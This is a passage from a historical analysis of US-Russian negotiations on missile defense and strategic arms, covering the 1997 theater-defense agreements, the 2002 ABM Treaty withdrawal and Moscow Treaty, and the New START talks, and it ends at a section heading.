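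Talbott's account probably understates the Russian interest. Yeltsin made his UN proposal five months before the summit at which he did Bush the favor, and Podvig describes a Russian missile defense industry that had lost its state funding and hoped for American contracts. But neither government was ready for the bureaucratic work of cooperation, and Washington never wanted much Russian technology. The episode shows that Moscow's opposition to large defenses was not fixed. Moscow could imagine an "appropriate relationship" that included more defense, as long as Russia helped run the system.

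### Where theater defense ends

Clinton's Pentagon concentrated on theater missile defense, or defense against shorter-range missiles such as the Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. The ABM Treaty allowed such defenses but prohibited giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing them for that purpose. It did not specify what level of performance would count as that ability. In 1993 the Pentagon concluded that testing its new theater interceptor, THAAD, would violate the treaty as both sides then understood it, and the United States asked Russia to negotiate a line between theater and strategic defenses.

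Speed was the natural way to distinguish theater missiles from strategic ones, since a missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers reaches about 5 kilometers per second and an intercontinental missile about 7. In November 1993 the United States proposed to define a theater defense as one that its owner had not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometers per second. This would have limited the tests but not the interceptor itself. Russia also wanted to cap the interceptor's speed at 3 kilometers per second and to discuss radars, numbers and deployment areas. THAAD would have met the speed cap, but other American projects would not have.

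In January 1995, before the negotiations had finished, the United States unilaterally declared THAAD compliant, and in April it carried out the first test. Russian officials had little basis for a formal complaint because they were still negotiating the rule, but they accused the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

In May 1995, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on principles for a settlement. The most important, recorded in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1995), was that theater defenses must not "pose a realistic threat to the strategic nuclear force" of the other side. This test was looser than the treaty's. An interceptor that could occasionally hit a strategic warhead would fail the treaty's test but might pass the new one, as long as Russia's overall ability to retaliate remained assured. The new test was also closer to the narrow definition, which is based on the outcome of retaliation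 rather than the ability of any single weapon.

The negotiators finished rules for slower interceptors in June 1996, but Russia refused to sign them without rules for faster ones. The presidents resolved the dispute at Helsinki in March 1997, and their governments signed the agreements in New York on September 26. The terms are in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* and the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement Concerning the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1997).

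| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed of test targets | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum range of test targets | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Status under the ABM Treaty | Compliant if tests respect these limits | No automatic approval; consultations on any concern |
| Basing in space | Not applicable, since all space-based interceptors count as faster | Banned |
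| Cap on interceptor speed | 3 km/s | None, but "no plans" to exceed 5.5 km/s from land or air, or 4.5 km/s from the sea |

Outside the agreements, Moscow also got an offer from Clinton of a START III limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, and the two sides postponed the final START II deadline to the end of 2007. The START III limit would spare Russia from building hundreds of missiles just to match the United States.

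Podvig thinks the agreements solved little. They did not limit the number of interceptors or the sensors in space that might let a theater system track strategic warheads, and a statement of "no plans" is not binding. American conservatives thought the agreements restricted missile defense too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Arms Control Spree At The Helsinki Summit* objected that the deal exposed American troops to missile attack and ruled out an effective defense in space. Clinton held the agreements back from the Senate until the Duma approved START II, and by then a larger program had overtaken them.

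### National missile defense

In July 1998 a commission appointed by Congress and led by former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned that hostile states might be able to strike the United States with missiles sooner than the intelligence agencies believed. Six weeks later North Korea launched a multi-stage rocket, which failed to put its satellite into orbit but seemed to confirm the warning. The ABM Treaty prohibited a defense of the national territory, but in March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to deploy one "as soon as technologically possible", and the House passed a similar bill in May.

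Clinton wanted to keep the ABM Treaty but amend it. The terms appear in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*. American negotiators gave these documents to the Russians in January 2000, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* obtained them in Moscow. Washington neither confirmed nor denied that they were genuine. Under the draft, each side could defend its whole territory with up to 100 interceptors in one region, use its existing early-warning radars to guide them, and build one more radar. After March 1, 2001, either side would be able to demand talks on a larger system. The Americans said openly that they expected to want a second site and about 200 interceptors in all.

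The talking points apply the standards of stability theory. They accept that a first strike combined with a large defense would be dangerous, but argue that this defense was too small to matter. A hundred interceptors could destroy at most 20 to 25 warheads accompanied by simple decoys, and far fewer accompanied by the decoys Russia had. Even after a surprise attack, Russia could retaliate with at least a few hundred warheads.

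Yuri Maslyukov, a Communist and former Duma member, applied the same standard and reached the opposite conclusion, because he expected Russia to have as few as 300 warheads in all by 2010. If only 10 percent survived a first strike, the rate the Senate committee had assumed for missiles in silos, 30 would be left, and 100 interceptors might stop most of those. The result depends heavily on how many Russian submarines were at sea and how many mobile missiles had left their garrisons. Maslyukov and the American negotiators agreed about what would make a defense destabilizing, but disagreed about the future size and readiness of the Russian force and about whether the Americans would stop at 100 interceptors.

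One American reassurance about stability fit poorly with the 1990 criteria because it relied on Russia keeping its missiles ready to fire. According to the talking points, Russia would probably launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads landed, and could then send about a thousand warheads. That may be true, but relying on quick launch brings back Schelling's problem of false alarms. The American argument did not rest on quick launch alone, since it also counted the Russian warheads that would survive an attack.

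Russian Defense Minister Igor Sergeyev predicted "an escalating battle between the shell and the armor", according to DVIDS, a US military news service. He proposed an alternative that would shoot missiles down soon after launch. Interceptors for this purpose have to be based near the country they guard against, so they threaten Russia's missiles less.

### The Duma's conditions

The Duma repeatedly put off START II, often for reasons unrelated to the treaty. It dropped a debate planned for December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and another set for April 2, 1999 after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. Many deputies also disliked Yeltsin. His successor, Vladimir Putin, faced a friendlier Duma after the elections of December 1999 and won the ratification vote on April 14, 2000.

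The Duma's ratification law, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, made START II depend on American decisions. Under Article 9, Russia would not exchange the documents that would bring the treaty into force until the United States had ratified the 1997 agreements on theater defense. Article 2 listed events that would entitle Russia to withdraw, beginning with American violations of START II and the end or breach of the ABM Treaty. Article 4 required a review of START II if the two sides had not concluded a START III by the end of 2003. START III was to let Russia structure its forces as it saw fit and prevent stored warheads from being quickly returned to missiles.

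Much of this follows from the narrow definition. The Duma also reserved the right to withdraw if anyone interfered with Russia's early-warning system, a classic stability concern. But Article 2 also covers any military decision by NATO or another state that threatened Russia's national security, and gives nuclear deployments in new NATO members only as an example. The law still uses "strategic stability" to mean the balance of strategic arms, and treats these broader grievances as grounds for leaving a treaty.

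The Republican majority in the Senate was reluctant to approve agreements that protected the ABM Treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Senate never ratified the 1997 protocol and that START II never entered into force. The treaty's ban on land-based MIRVs, the clearest rule anyone had derived from the 1990 text, therefore never bound either side. Russia formally abandoned START II in 2002.

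### The statements of Cologne and Moscow

During these disputes, the presidents kept issuing joint statements about strategic stability. Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on one in Cologne on June 20, 1999, which Disarmament Diplomacy published in *US-Russia Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Issues* (1999). Clinton and Putin agreed on another in Moscow on June 4, 2000, which the Washington File published as *Joint Clinton-Putin Statement on Strategic Stability* (2000). Neither statement reproduces the 1990 definition.

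| | Washington, 1990 | Cologne, 1999 | Moscow, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-strike incentives | Remove them | No mention | No mention |
| Survivability | Improve it | No mention | No mention |
| Warheads | Spread them over more vehicles | Reduce them and prevent a rapid build-up | Reduce strategic forces |
| Offense and defense | "Appropriate relationship" | ABM Treaty fundamental to further cuts | Neither to be considered "in isolation" |
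| ABM Treaty | Not named | "Cornerstone of strategic stability" | "Cornerstone of strategic stability" |
| Spread of missiles | No mention | Shared concern | "Potentially significant change in the strategic situation" |

In 1990 the two governments had listed properties that their forces should have, but by 1999 they were citing the ABM Treaty instead. On paper this was a Russian gain, since Soviet negotiators had failed to get the treaty into the 1990 text. The Moscow statement also adopted the offense-defense interrelationship, the claim that offensive weapons and defenses must be considered together because a state's need for the former depends on the defenses it faces. Karpov had argued for much the same thing in 1990.

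Both statements also include language the Americans wanted, recalling that the ABM Treaty allows the parties to consider changes in the strategic situation and proposals to increase the treaty's "viability". In Cologne, Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, told reporters that the Russians had agreed for the first time to discuss the changes that a national defense might require. But the text only affirmed the treaty's existing obligation, dating from 1972, to consider such proposals. It also said that strategic stability could grow stronger "only if there is compliance with existing agreements", which Moscow could quote against any American deployment.

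By June 2000, both governments called the ABM Treaty a "cornerstone" but meant incompatible policies by it. Moscow wanted to leave the treaty's ban on national defenses unchanged, while Washington wanted to keep the treaty in force but amend it to allow the defense Congress had voted for. The United States had conceded in its talking points that January that the planned system "contravenes the current provisions of the ABM Treaty". Both governments still judged a defense by whether it could block retaliation, so they retained more of the narrow concept than their quarrel suggests, but they no longer had a common policy on defenses, if they had ever had one.

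At the Moscow summit, Clinton offered Putin deeper cuts in offensive weapons in exchange for a limited national missile defense. Putin declined. According to Talbott, he preferred to see whether he could get better terms from the next president.

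## The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, 2001 to 2002

George W. Bush, who succeeded Clinton in January 2001, also offered Russia deep cuts in nuclear weapons together with a limited American missile defense. But Clinton had wanted to amend the ABM Treaty to allow a particular system, while Bush wanted to leave it. He proposed replacing the treaty with a "new strategic framework", a loose set of understandings for two countries that were no longer enemies. He gave Russia the required six months' notice on December 13, 2001, and the United States withdrew on June 13, 2002.

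### The argument for withdrawal

Bush (2001), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, made most of his case on May 1. The Defense Department developed it in a review of nuclear policy that it sent to Congress the following winter, and the withdrawal notice repeated it in legal form. The argument had four premises:

1. Russia was no longer an enemy.
2. The danger now came from small hostile states with a few missiles.
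3. Mutual vulnerability, in which each country can destroy the other, was an unsuitable basis for relations with Russia.
4. Limited defenses against the small states would not threaten Russia.

If all four were true, the treaty banned a defense that the United States needed and gave it nothing valuable in return.

Putin accepted that the two countries were not enemies. When he first met Bush, at Brdo Castle in Slovenia on June 16, he said he had never considered the United States a threat, even during the Cold War. His remark appears in the White House's *Restricted Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2001), which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, obtained through a lawsuit in December 2025.

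The Pentagon was less sure that the friendship would last. Its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2002) called a nuclear conflict with Russia "plausible" but "not expected". The Pentagon planned to keep a "responsive force" of extra warheads in storage. Some bombs could return to service within days or weeks, while reloading a squadron of land-based missiles might take a year. In a passage marked secret, the review said that the United States might have to revise its nuclear forces if relations with Russia became much worse.

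That was prudent, but it conceded the main objection to building policy on friendship, which is that relations can break down faster than governments can negotiate new treaties. By 2007 Putin was publicly attacking American policy. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Bush told him that year, regarding missile defense, "I must confess I didn't realize the harshness of your reaction."

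Bush argued that some hostile governments might not fear retaliation, or might use a few missiles to keep the United States from helping an ally. For example, he said, an American-led coalition might not have liberated Kuwait in 1991 if Iraq had been able to make nuclear threats. After the September 11 attacks, he extended the argument to terrorists. At a press conference in Shanghai in October, he said the attacks had made it "clearer than ever" that the treaty was outdated and dangerous. According to the Arms Control Association, Putin replied that he could hardly agree that terrorists would be able to capture and use intercontinental missiles.

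Putin was right about terrorists, who have never acquired such missiles, but the record on states is mixed. The Pentagon's review listed North Korea, Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya as having active programs for missiles and weapons of mass destruction. American inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, but North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006 and intercontinental missiles in 2017. The North Korean case is a good reason to build a limited defense but a weaker reason to leave the treaty, because Clinton's proposed amendment would have permitted a defense against North Korea.

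The most radical part of the argument was its rejection of mutual vulnerability. "A reliance on blowing each other up is not stability," Bush told Putin at Brdo, adding that the treaty "codifies hostility, not stability". In public that day, he spoke of moving "beyond mutually assured destruction and toward mutually earned respect", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *President Bush Visit to Europe* (2001). In the foreword to the *Nuclear Posture Review Report*, Rumsfeld promised that the United States would stop planning its forces as though Russia were a smaller Soviet Union. At a briefing the next day, Assistant Secretary of Defense J. D. Crouch called mutual assured destruction "a very inappropriate relationship" with a country that was helping to fight terrorism.

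Bush used "stability" to mean the quality of a political relationship, which is close to the broadest of Warner's three senses. In the 1990 statement, the term had a narrower meaning that concerned weapons. In 2001, then, Bush moved away from the narrow definition while Putin defended a treaty based on it.

Bush's position also had a logical difficulty, because the same system could not both end mutual vulnerability and reassure Moscow. Mutual vulnerability is a physical condition that exists as long as each side has many warheads the other cannot stop, and both sides planned to keep about 2,000. If limited defenses left Russia's ability to retaliate intact, as the administration insisted, the United States would remain as vulnerable to Russia as before. A defender of Bush could fairly reply that British and French missiles can also reach American cities, and the United States does not organize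 its relations with Britain or France around that fact. But this reply again makes the case depend on Russia remaining a friend.

Whether limited defenses would threaten Russia depended on how limited they were. Daalder and Lindsay (2001), two American foreign policy scholars, complained the day after Bush's speech that he had not explained what kind of defenses he would build. Clinton's draft amendment would have allowed 100 interceptors, though his negotiators expected to ask for more. After the withdrawal there was no limit, and within a few years Washington was planning interceptors in Europe. *The Indispensable Link*, Stefanovich's account of Russian thinking about missile defense, explains that Moscow worries less about existing interceptors than about the lack of any limit on future ones, which might stop the Russian missiles that survived an American first strike.

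The Pentagon's review gave some support to that fear. The department suggested that precision weapons linked to real-time intelligence might dissuade a potential adversary from "investing heavily in mobile ballistic missiles". It did not name the adversary, but Russia relied on such missiles surviving an attack.

Suslov (2020), in *S – Strategic Stability*, nevertheless reports that the prevailing view among Russian experts is that no American defense could prevent Russia from retaliating in the foreseeable future. Bush's reassurance was therefore probably correct about the system he could build in the 2000s, but the treaty had been the only legal guarantee that later American defenses would also be too limited to prevent Russian retaliation.

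### Why the talks of 2001 failed

At Brdo, Putin asked Bush about the treaty, "What does it prevent you from doing?" He suggested that specialists from both countries work out the answer. Bush replied that Putin himself had spoken of intercepting missiles at launch, and that the treaty prevented this. The treaty did ban the development and testing of interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space, and in his May speech Bush had mentioned ships and aircraft as possible bases.

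Amendments to the treaty could have lifted particular bans. But the administration had not chosen a missile defense design and wanted to explore every option, so it could not say which exemptions it needed.

In Genoa on July 22, Bush and Putin agreed to begin intensive consultations on "the interrelated subjects of offensive and defensive systems". The statement again linked offense and defense, and each side could still use that link for its own purposes. Bush could offer cuts in offensive weapons to make defenses easier to accept, while Putin could make the cuts conditional on limits to defenses. When Russian newspapers treated the statement as a retreat, Putin told his cabinet that there had been "no principal breakthrough" and that Russia still adhered to the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

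The Russian position softened. CBS News reported that Putin thought the two sides could set conditions for the new American systems within the existing treaty, "without violating its essence". The network took this as the clearest signal yet that Moscow might stop objecting to the tests. On November 8, a few days before visiting the United States, Putin told Bush by telephone that the treaty should allow "needed flexibility".

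Bush then gave Putin two options, recorded in the White House's *Telcon with President Putin of Russia* (2001). If Russia accepted unrestricted testing, the United States would share information about the tests and stay in the treaty "for a period of time". If Russia did not, the United States would give notice of withdrawal and keep looking for an agreement. The first option would have preserved the ban on deploying a national missile defense, but presumably only until the United States had a system ready to deploy. Putin promised to think about it and mentioned "nuances" that he wanted to discuss in person.

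The discussions in Washington and at Bush's ranch in Texas did not produce a deal. At a press conference with Bush on November 13, Putin said that Russia's position on missile defense was unchanged. In a White House meeting that day, he also slightly broadened the concept of strategic stability. According to the White House's *Expanded Meeting with Vladimir Putin President of the Russian Federation* (2001), he told the Americans that it covered tactical nuclear missiles as well as ballistic ones, because tactical missiles could reach Russia from outside the United States. The 1990 statement had dealt only with strategic arms, but Putin's reason for including tactical missiles still concerned nuclear attack.

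The United States also pressed Russia to withdraw from the treaty jointly. Putin disclosed this in December, saying he had refused in order to protect the legal basis of disarmament. A joint withdrawal would have helped Bush show that the new framework was shared, but Russia would have given up its strongest legal complaint against American defenses without receiving any limit on them in return.

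Putin was willing to loosen the rules on testing as long as some rules remained, but Bush wanted none that could restrict a future missile defense design. They handled the break politely. Bush had promised by telephone not to put Putin "in an awkward position". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Russian newspapers later reported that Putin had learned the exact date of the announcement while in Texas. The telephone record shows that Putin probably had some advance warning, but it does not confirm that he knew the date.

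### Putin's reply and the end of START II

Putin responded to the withdrawal notice on the day Bush gave it. Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated the response there in his *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001). Putin called the decision mistaken but said he was completely confident that it did "not create a threat to the national security of the Russian Federation", because Russia had long had an effective system for overcoming missile defenses. He warned against a "legal vacuum in the field of strategic stability" and asked for a binding agreement to reduce each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. Washington welcomed the statement and agreed that the decision did not threaten Russia.

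Putin's complaint was thus about the loss of rules, not an immediate loss of security. He may also have been making the best of a decision he could not prevent. Suslov offers a further explanation, that Moscow valued approximate parity and mutual assured destruction as the last marks of its equality with the United States, and arms control treaties as recognition of that status. On this account, when the American president declared both obsolete, he was offering Russia friendship but removing its special rank.

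On June 14, 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for bringing START II into force no longer existed. Russia no longer considered itself bound by the obligation under international law not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it had signed while waiting for it to take effect. Because START II was not in force, Russia could not withdraw from it, although many accounts describe the announcement as a withdrawal.

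Each government blamed the other for START II's failure to enter into force. The Russian Foreign Ministry claimed that the United States had declined to ratify both START II and the 1997 agreements on theater defense. This was half right, since the Senate had approved START II itself in 1996 but never approved the later agreements. In a letter to Bush intended for the Senate, Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that Russia had placed "unacceptable conditions" on its ratification.

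The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty helped free Russia to keep its land-based missiles with MIRVs, despite the 1990 advice against concentrating warheads. The United States still planned to retire all 50 of its ten-warhead Peacekeepers, and so followed that advice in part of its own force.

### Russian weapons against missile defense

Russian officials later presented a new generation of weapons as the answer to American defenses. Putin revealed several of them in March 2018, and the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that the American missile defense "umbrella" was full of holes. The best known is the Avangard, a vehicle that glides toward its target after a large missile releases it at very high speed. An ordinary warhead follows an arc that the defender's computers can predict, but the Avangard flies lower and can maneuver, so an interceptor's crew cannot easily tell where it will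 be.

Accounts differ on when Russia began developing weapons to overcome any future missile defense. Suslov writes that this work started "immediately after" the American withdrawal and included both heavy missiles and hypersonic vehicles. Stefanovich traces the Avangard hypersonic vehicle to a Soviet project called Albatross, which allegedly began in the late 1980s as a response to Reagan's SDI. He writes that the project received a substantial push after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and that Russian leaders alluded to it as early as 2004. Russia deployed the first Avangards in late 2019.

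Stefanovich's chronology is more convincing than Suslov's, and it fits Putin's claim in December 2001 that Russia already had the means to penetrate defenses. The push after the withdrawal is plausible but harder to document. Stefanovich's source is a history that the state news agency TASS published in December 2018, when Moscow was advertising the weapon. The program was also small, with four launchers in place by the end of 2020 and 12 planned by 2027, which suggests insurance against future defenses more than a response to an urgent threat.

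The legal connection is better established than any of these dates. START II would have prohibited the new heavy missile that Russia later built.

### The Moscow Treaty

Bush had announced in November 2001 that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He was prepared to do this without a treaty, and Crouch told reporters that the administration wanted to make the cuts without waiting for "Cold War arms control treaties". Putin wanted a binding document, and Bush agreed to one. The presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, on May 24, 2002.

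The 2002 Moscow Treaty had five short articles and one substantive limit, which was that neither country could have more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by December 31, 2012. Each would decide for itself which missiles, submarines and bombers to keep. There were no intermediate targets, so either side could postpone most of its reductions until the final year. The treaty also expired on the day the limit took effect. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice and, unlike under the ABM Treaty, did not have to claim that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

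The two governments did not agree on how to count warheads. The Americans counted warheads on missiles in their launchers and weapons stored at bomber bases, apart from a few spares, but not warheads assigned to submarines under repair. They could also remove warheads from missiles, store them and count this as a reduction. The Russians suggested that they would cut their forces by eliminating or converting missiles and bombers, but never committed to a method.

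Even the English and Russian titles of the 2002 Moscow Treaty differed. The Americans chose "strategic offensive reductions" for the English title to show that the treaty was about warheads rather than missiles and bombers. That phrase did not translate well, so the Russian title refers to reductions in strategic offensive "potential". The Bush administration assured the Senate that the two titles meant the same thing.

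Putin had asked for irreversible and verifiable cuts, but the Moscow Treaty required neither destruction of warheads nor inspections. The two countries relied on START for verification, though it was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the new limit would apply. Suslov acknowledges that the treaty was shallower than its predecessors but argues that Moscow valued it because it preserved arms control with the United States.

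### What remained of the 1990 criteria

The presidents signed a Joint Declaration on the New Strategic Relationship on the same day. The treaty refers to "international stability" and the declaration to "strategic security", but neither contains the term "strategic stability". Bush used that term a month later, when he urged the Senate to approve the treaty.

| Criterion of June 1990 | Treaty and declaration of May 2002 |
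|---|---|
| Remove incentives for a nuclear first strike | No mention |
| Improve survivability | No mention; each side chooses its own forces |
| Put fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle | No rule; only the total number of warheads counts |
| Establish an appropriate relationship between offenses and defenses | Reference to the Genoa statement, but no limit on defenses |
| Reduce strategic arsenals | Kept, with a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads |
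| Increase openness and predictability | Kept as an aim, with START as the means |

The two documents kept aims common to almost any arms agreement but dropped those that distinguish a stable force from an unstable one. A country could have met the limit with 200 vulnerable missiles carrying ten warheads each. In the worked example above, this kind of force gives an advantage to whichever side strikes first.

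The omission was deliberate. The Moscow Treaty's preamble mentions "mutual security", but the administration told the Senate that this referred to the friendly nature of the relationship and did "not imply a specific relationship between the Parties' forces". It added that the preamble's reference to the Genoa statement created no obligations about defenses. In 1990 the two governments had at least agreed that there should be an appropriate relationship between offense and defense.

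The declaration offered cooperation on missile defense instead of limits. The two countries would exchange information about their programs, invite each other to observe tests and try to open a joint center for sharing early-warning data. They would also study joint exercises and research, and "explore" practical cooperation on defenses for Europe through the new NATO-Russia Council. In April, Putin had asked Bush to come to Rome to help launch the council, and told him that having it in place before NATO invited new members would "reduce the tension and pressure in my country", according to Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026).

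Like the Global Protection System of 1992, most of these promises only committed the governments to study or discuss something, and none gave Russia a say in how large American defenses would become. Clinton and Putin had already agreed in June 2000 to build the early-warning center, but it never opened.

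## The dispute over offense and defense in New START

The Moscow Treaty did not limit missile defenses, and in 2007 the Bush administration began negotiating to extend American defenses to Europe. It wanted to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to guard against long-range missiles that Iran might build. That June, Putin suggested that the Americans use a radar Russia leased in Azerbaijan instead. Washington was interested in the radar's data but would not give up the two sites. Poland signed an agreement in August 2008, while Russian troops were in Georgia. In November Russia's new president, Dmitry Medvedev, threatened to station short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory next to Poland.

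Ten interceptors were few compared with Russia's nuclear force. Moscow objected more to the fact that nothing would stop the United States from adding others, as it had with Clinton's proposed defense. Barack Obama, who became president in January 2009, was unenthusiastic about the plan. He also had little time to negotiate a replacement for START, which would expire that December along with its inspections.

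### From London to Prague

Obama and Medvedev met in London on April 1, 2009, and agreed to negotiate a replacement for START. They did not discuss the Polish and Czech missile defense sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia agree to seek warhead cuts*. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, maintains that Obama agreed in London to wording that recognized a link between offensive and defensive weapons. But in the passage of the joint statement quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the presidents acknowledged that "differences remain over the purposes" of missile defense in Europe and promised only that their governments would discuss the link.

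By May the two sides were discussing how to word the link between offense and defense. *Cable 09MOSCOW1347*, an American record published by WikiLeaks, reports that the chief US negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, asked her counterpart, Anatoly Antonov, whether Russia had language to propose. Antonov promised a text before the June meetings in Geneva. He noted that START's preamble had recognized the same link, but that the situation had changed. The biggest change was the end of the ABM Treaty, which START's preamble had referred to and which had set definite limits on defenses. The new preamble would have to describe a relationship that no treaty regulated.

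In June Medvedev increased Russia's demands, offering to cut its delivery vehicles to a fraction of the START level only if Washington addressed Russian concerns about missile defense and the treaty "clearly laid out" the relationship between offense and defense. On July 6, the presidents signed a Joint Understanding in Moscow. According to BASIC's *Full text of Joint Understanding for START follow-on released*, it committed them to include two provisions in the treaty, one on the relationship between offensive and defensive arms and one on how long-range ballistic missiles "in a non-nuclear configuration" affect strategic stability. The presidents did not say what either provision would require.

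On September 17 Obama replaced the Bush plan with a four-phase European system. Ships with smaller interceptors would come first, in 2011, followed by land bases in Romania in 2015 and Poland in 2018. The last phase, planned for about 2020, would add a faster interceptor with some ability to stop intercontinental missiles. The new plan removed the ten interceptors Moscow had protested, but it was open-ended, and its last phase was the most likely to worry Russian planners.

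The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argued that this reversal encouraged Moscow to press for limits on defenses in the treaty. The reversal may have made Moscow more insistent, but Medvedev had publicly demanded such limits three months earlier.

The presidents approved a deal in principle by telephone on January 27, 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear*. Missile defense came up again in early February, when a new Russian military doctrine listed it among the country's military dangers and Romania announced that it would host American interceptors. Russian officials said the announcement surprised them. The American ambassador in Moscow, John Beyrle, then wrote on his blog that the treaty would refer to missile defenses. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the State Department denied any direct link between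 those defenses and the cuts. Both statements proved correct, because the treaty's preamble mentions the relationship between offensive arms and missile defenses, but the treaty does not limit the number or quality of interceptors.

Some senators suspected a secret bargain, and Jim DeMint demanded the negotiating record. Gottemoeller told the Foreign Relations Committee that there had been "no backroom deals" on missile defense or anything else, according to The Moscow Times. Russia's later conduct supports her. If Moscow had held a private American promise, it would probably have cited it when the interceptors began to arrive, but it spent those years asking for a promise.

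### What the treaty contains

Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010. The text published by the U.S. Department of State limits each side to 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. Each side chooses the composition of its own force. The list of Russian missiles includes the ten-warhead SS-18, under its Russian name, RS-20. The treaty restored inspections and lowered the totals, but did not directly address the concentration of warheads that the 1990 statement had warned against.

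The preamble deals with missile defense in one sentence, which makes three assertions:

1. An interrelationship exists between strategic offensive and strategic defensive arms.
2. It "will become more important as strategic nuclear arms are reduced".
3. "Current" strategic defensive arms do not undermine the viability and effectiveness of either side's strategic offensive arms.

The first two statements repeat the reasoning behind the Soviet reading of 1990, that a smaller force is easier for a given defense to blunt. An American official could accept both as arithmetic. The third is harder to interpret because of the word "current". To a Russian reader, agreeing that current defenses were harmless implied that larger ones might not be, while to an American reader, Russia had agreed that the defenses of April 2010 posed no threat and the two governments had agreed nothing about later ones.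 The wording allows both readings, and both fit the narrow definition of strategic stability, since the "viability and effectiveness" of a missile force means its ability to retaliate.

New START's articles contain one restriction on missile defenses. Neither side may put interceptors in launchers built for intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles, or put such missiles in launchers built for interceptors. The ban means inspectors don't have to work out which kind of missile a silo contains, and it stops a country from hiding extra offensive missiles among its interceptors. It exempts silos that the United States had already converted for interceptors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the American military had no plans to convert more, so the United States gave up little by accepting the ban. Another clause keeps interceptors outside the treaty's numerical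 limits by exempting missiles that a country has developed and tested only to intercept objects above the earth's surface.

The term "strategic stability" appears only once in New START's preamble and articles, where the two sides declare themselves "mindful of the impact of conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs on strategic stability". (SLBMs are submarine-launched ballistic missiles.) The 1990 statement referred to conventional weapons at most by implication, in the phrase "any strategic offensive arms". New START mentions them explicitly but does not specify whether their impact is good or bad.

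The sentence refers to conventional prompt global strike, an American idea for non-nuclear weapons that could hit a target almost anywhere in the world within about an hour. The Bush administration had wanted to put four conventional warheads on each of 24 Trident missiles, with two of these missiles on each of 12 submarines. Congress refused to pay for it, partly because Russia might mistake the launch of a conventional Trident for a nuclear attack.

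New START would also have constrained such a force, because for ballistic missiles it counts every reentry vehicle (the part that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere), whatever is inside. Its limit on bomber weapons refers only to "nuclear warheads". The 24 conventional Tridents would have taken up 24 of the 700 missiles and bombers allowed and 96 of the 1,550 warheads. The United States could still have built them, but each would have taken the place of a nuclear missile. As a compromise, Russia got a cap on the conventional weapons that most resembled nuclear ones, and the United States kept its right to deploy them.

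The compromise did not cover weapons that follow a non-ballistic path. A boost-glide vehicle rises on a rocket and then glides through the atmosphere for most of its flight, so it may fall outside the treaty's definition of a ballistic missile. Either side may raise the question of a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body set up to run the treaty. The treaty does not specify what happens if the commission cannot agree, or whether the weapon's owner must wait for its answer.

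### Two statements before the signing

Both governments explained their interpretations of the treaty before they signed it. According to Interfax's *Russia to Make Unilateral Declaration When Signing START Treaty* (2010), Medvedev's aide Sergei Prikhodko told reporters on April 2 that Russia might withdraw if American defenses grew enough, in quantity or quality, to threaten its security. The U.S. Department of Defense (2010) published the formal statements, which are dated April 7.

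The Russian statement first declares that the treaty can be effective and viable only if there is "no qualitative or quantitative build-up" in American missile defenses. Read alone, this would make almost any new interceptor a reason to withdraw. The next sentence is milder, and counts a build-up as an extraordinary event under the withdrawal article only if it threatens Russia's strategic nuclear forces. The United States replied that it took note of the statement, that its defenses were "not intended to affect the strategic balance with Russia", and that it would keep improving and deploying them.

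The Soviet Union had attached a similar warning to START in 1991, but tied it to an event everyone would recognize, an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The 2010 version depended on a judgment about capability, and nobody had agreed how many interceptors, of what speed, would amount to a threat. Moscow could therefore object to any deployment, but could not easily show that a particular one posed one.

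Each president thus signed knowing how the other understood the relationship between offense and defense. In Prague, Medvedev said that what happened to missile defense mattered to Russia and that "we will watch how these processes develop", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, Medvedev sign nuclear arms treaty*.

### Ratification on incompatible terms

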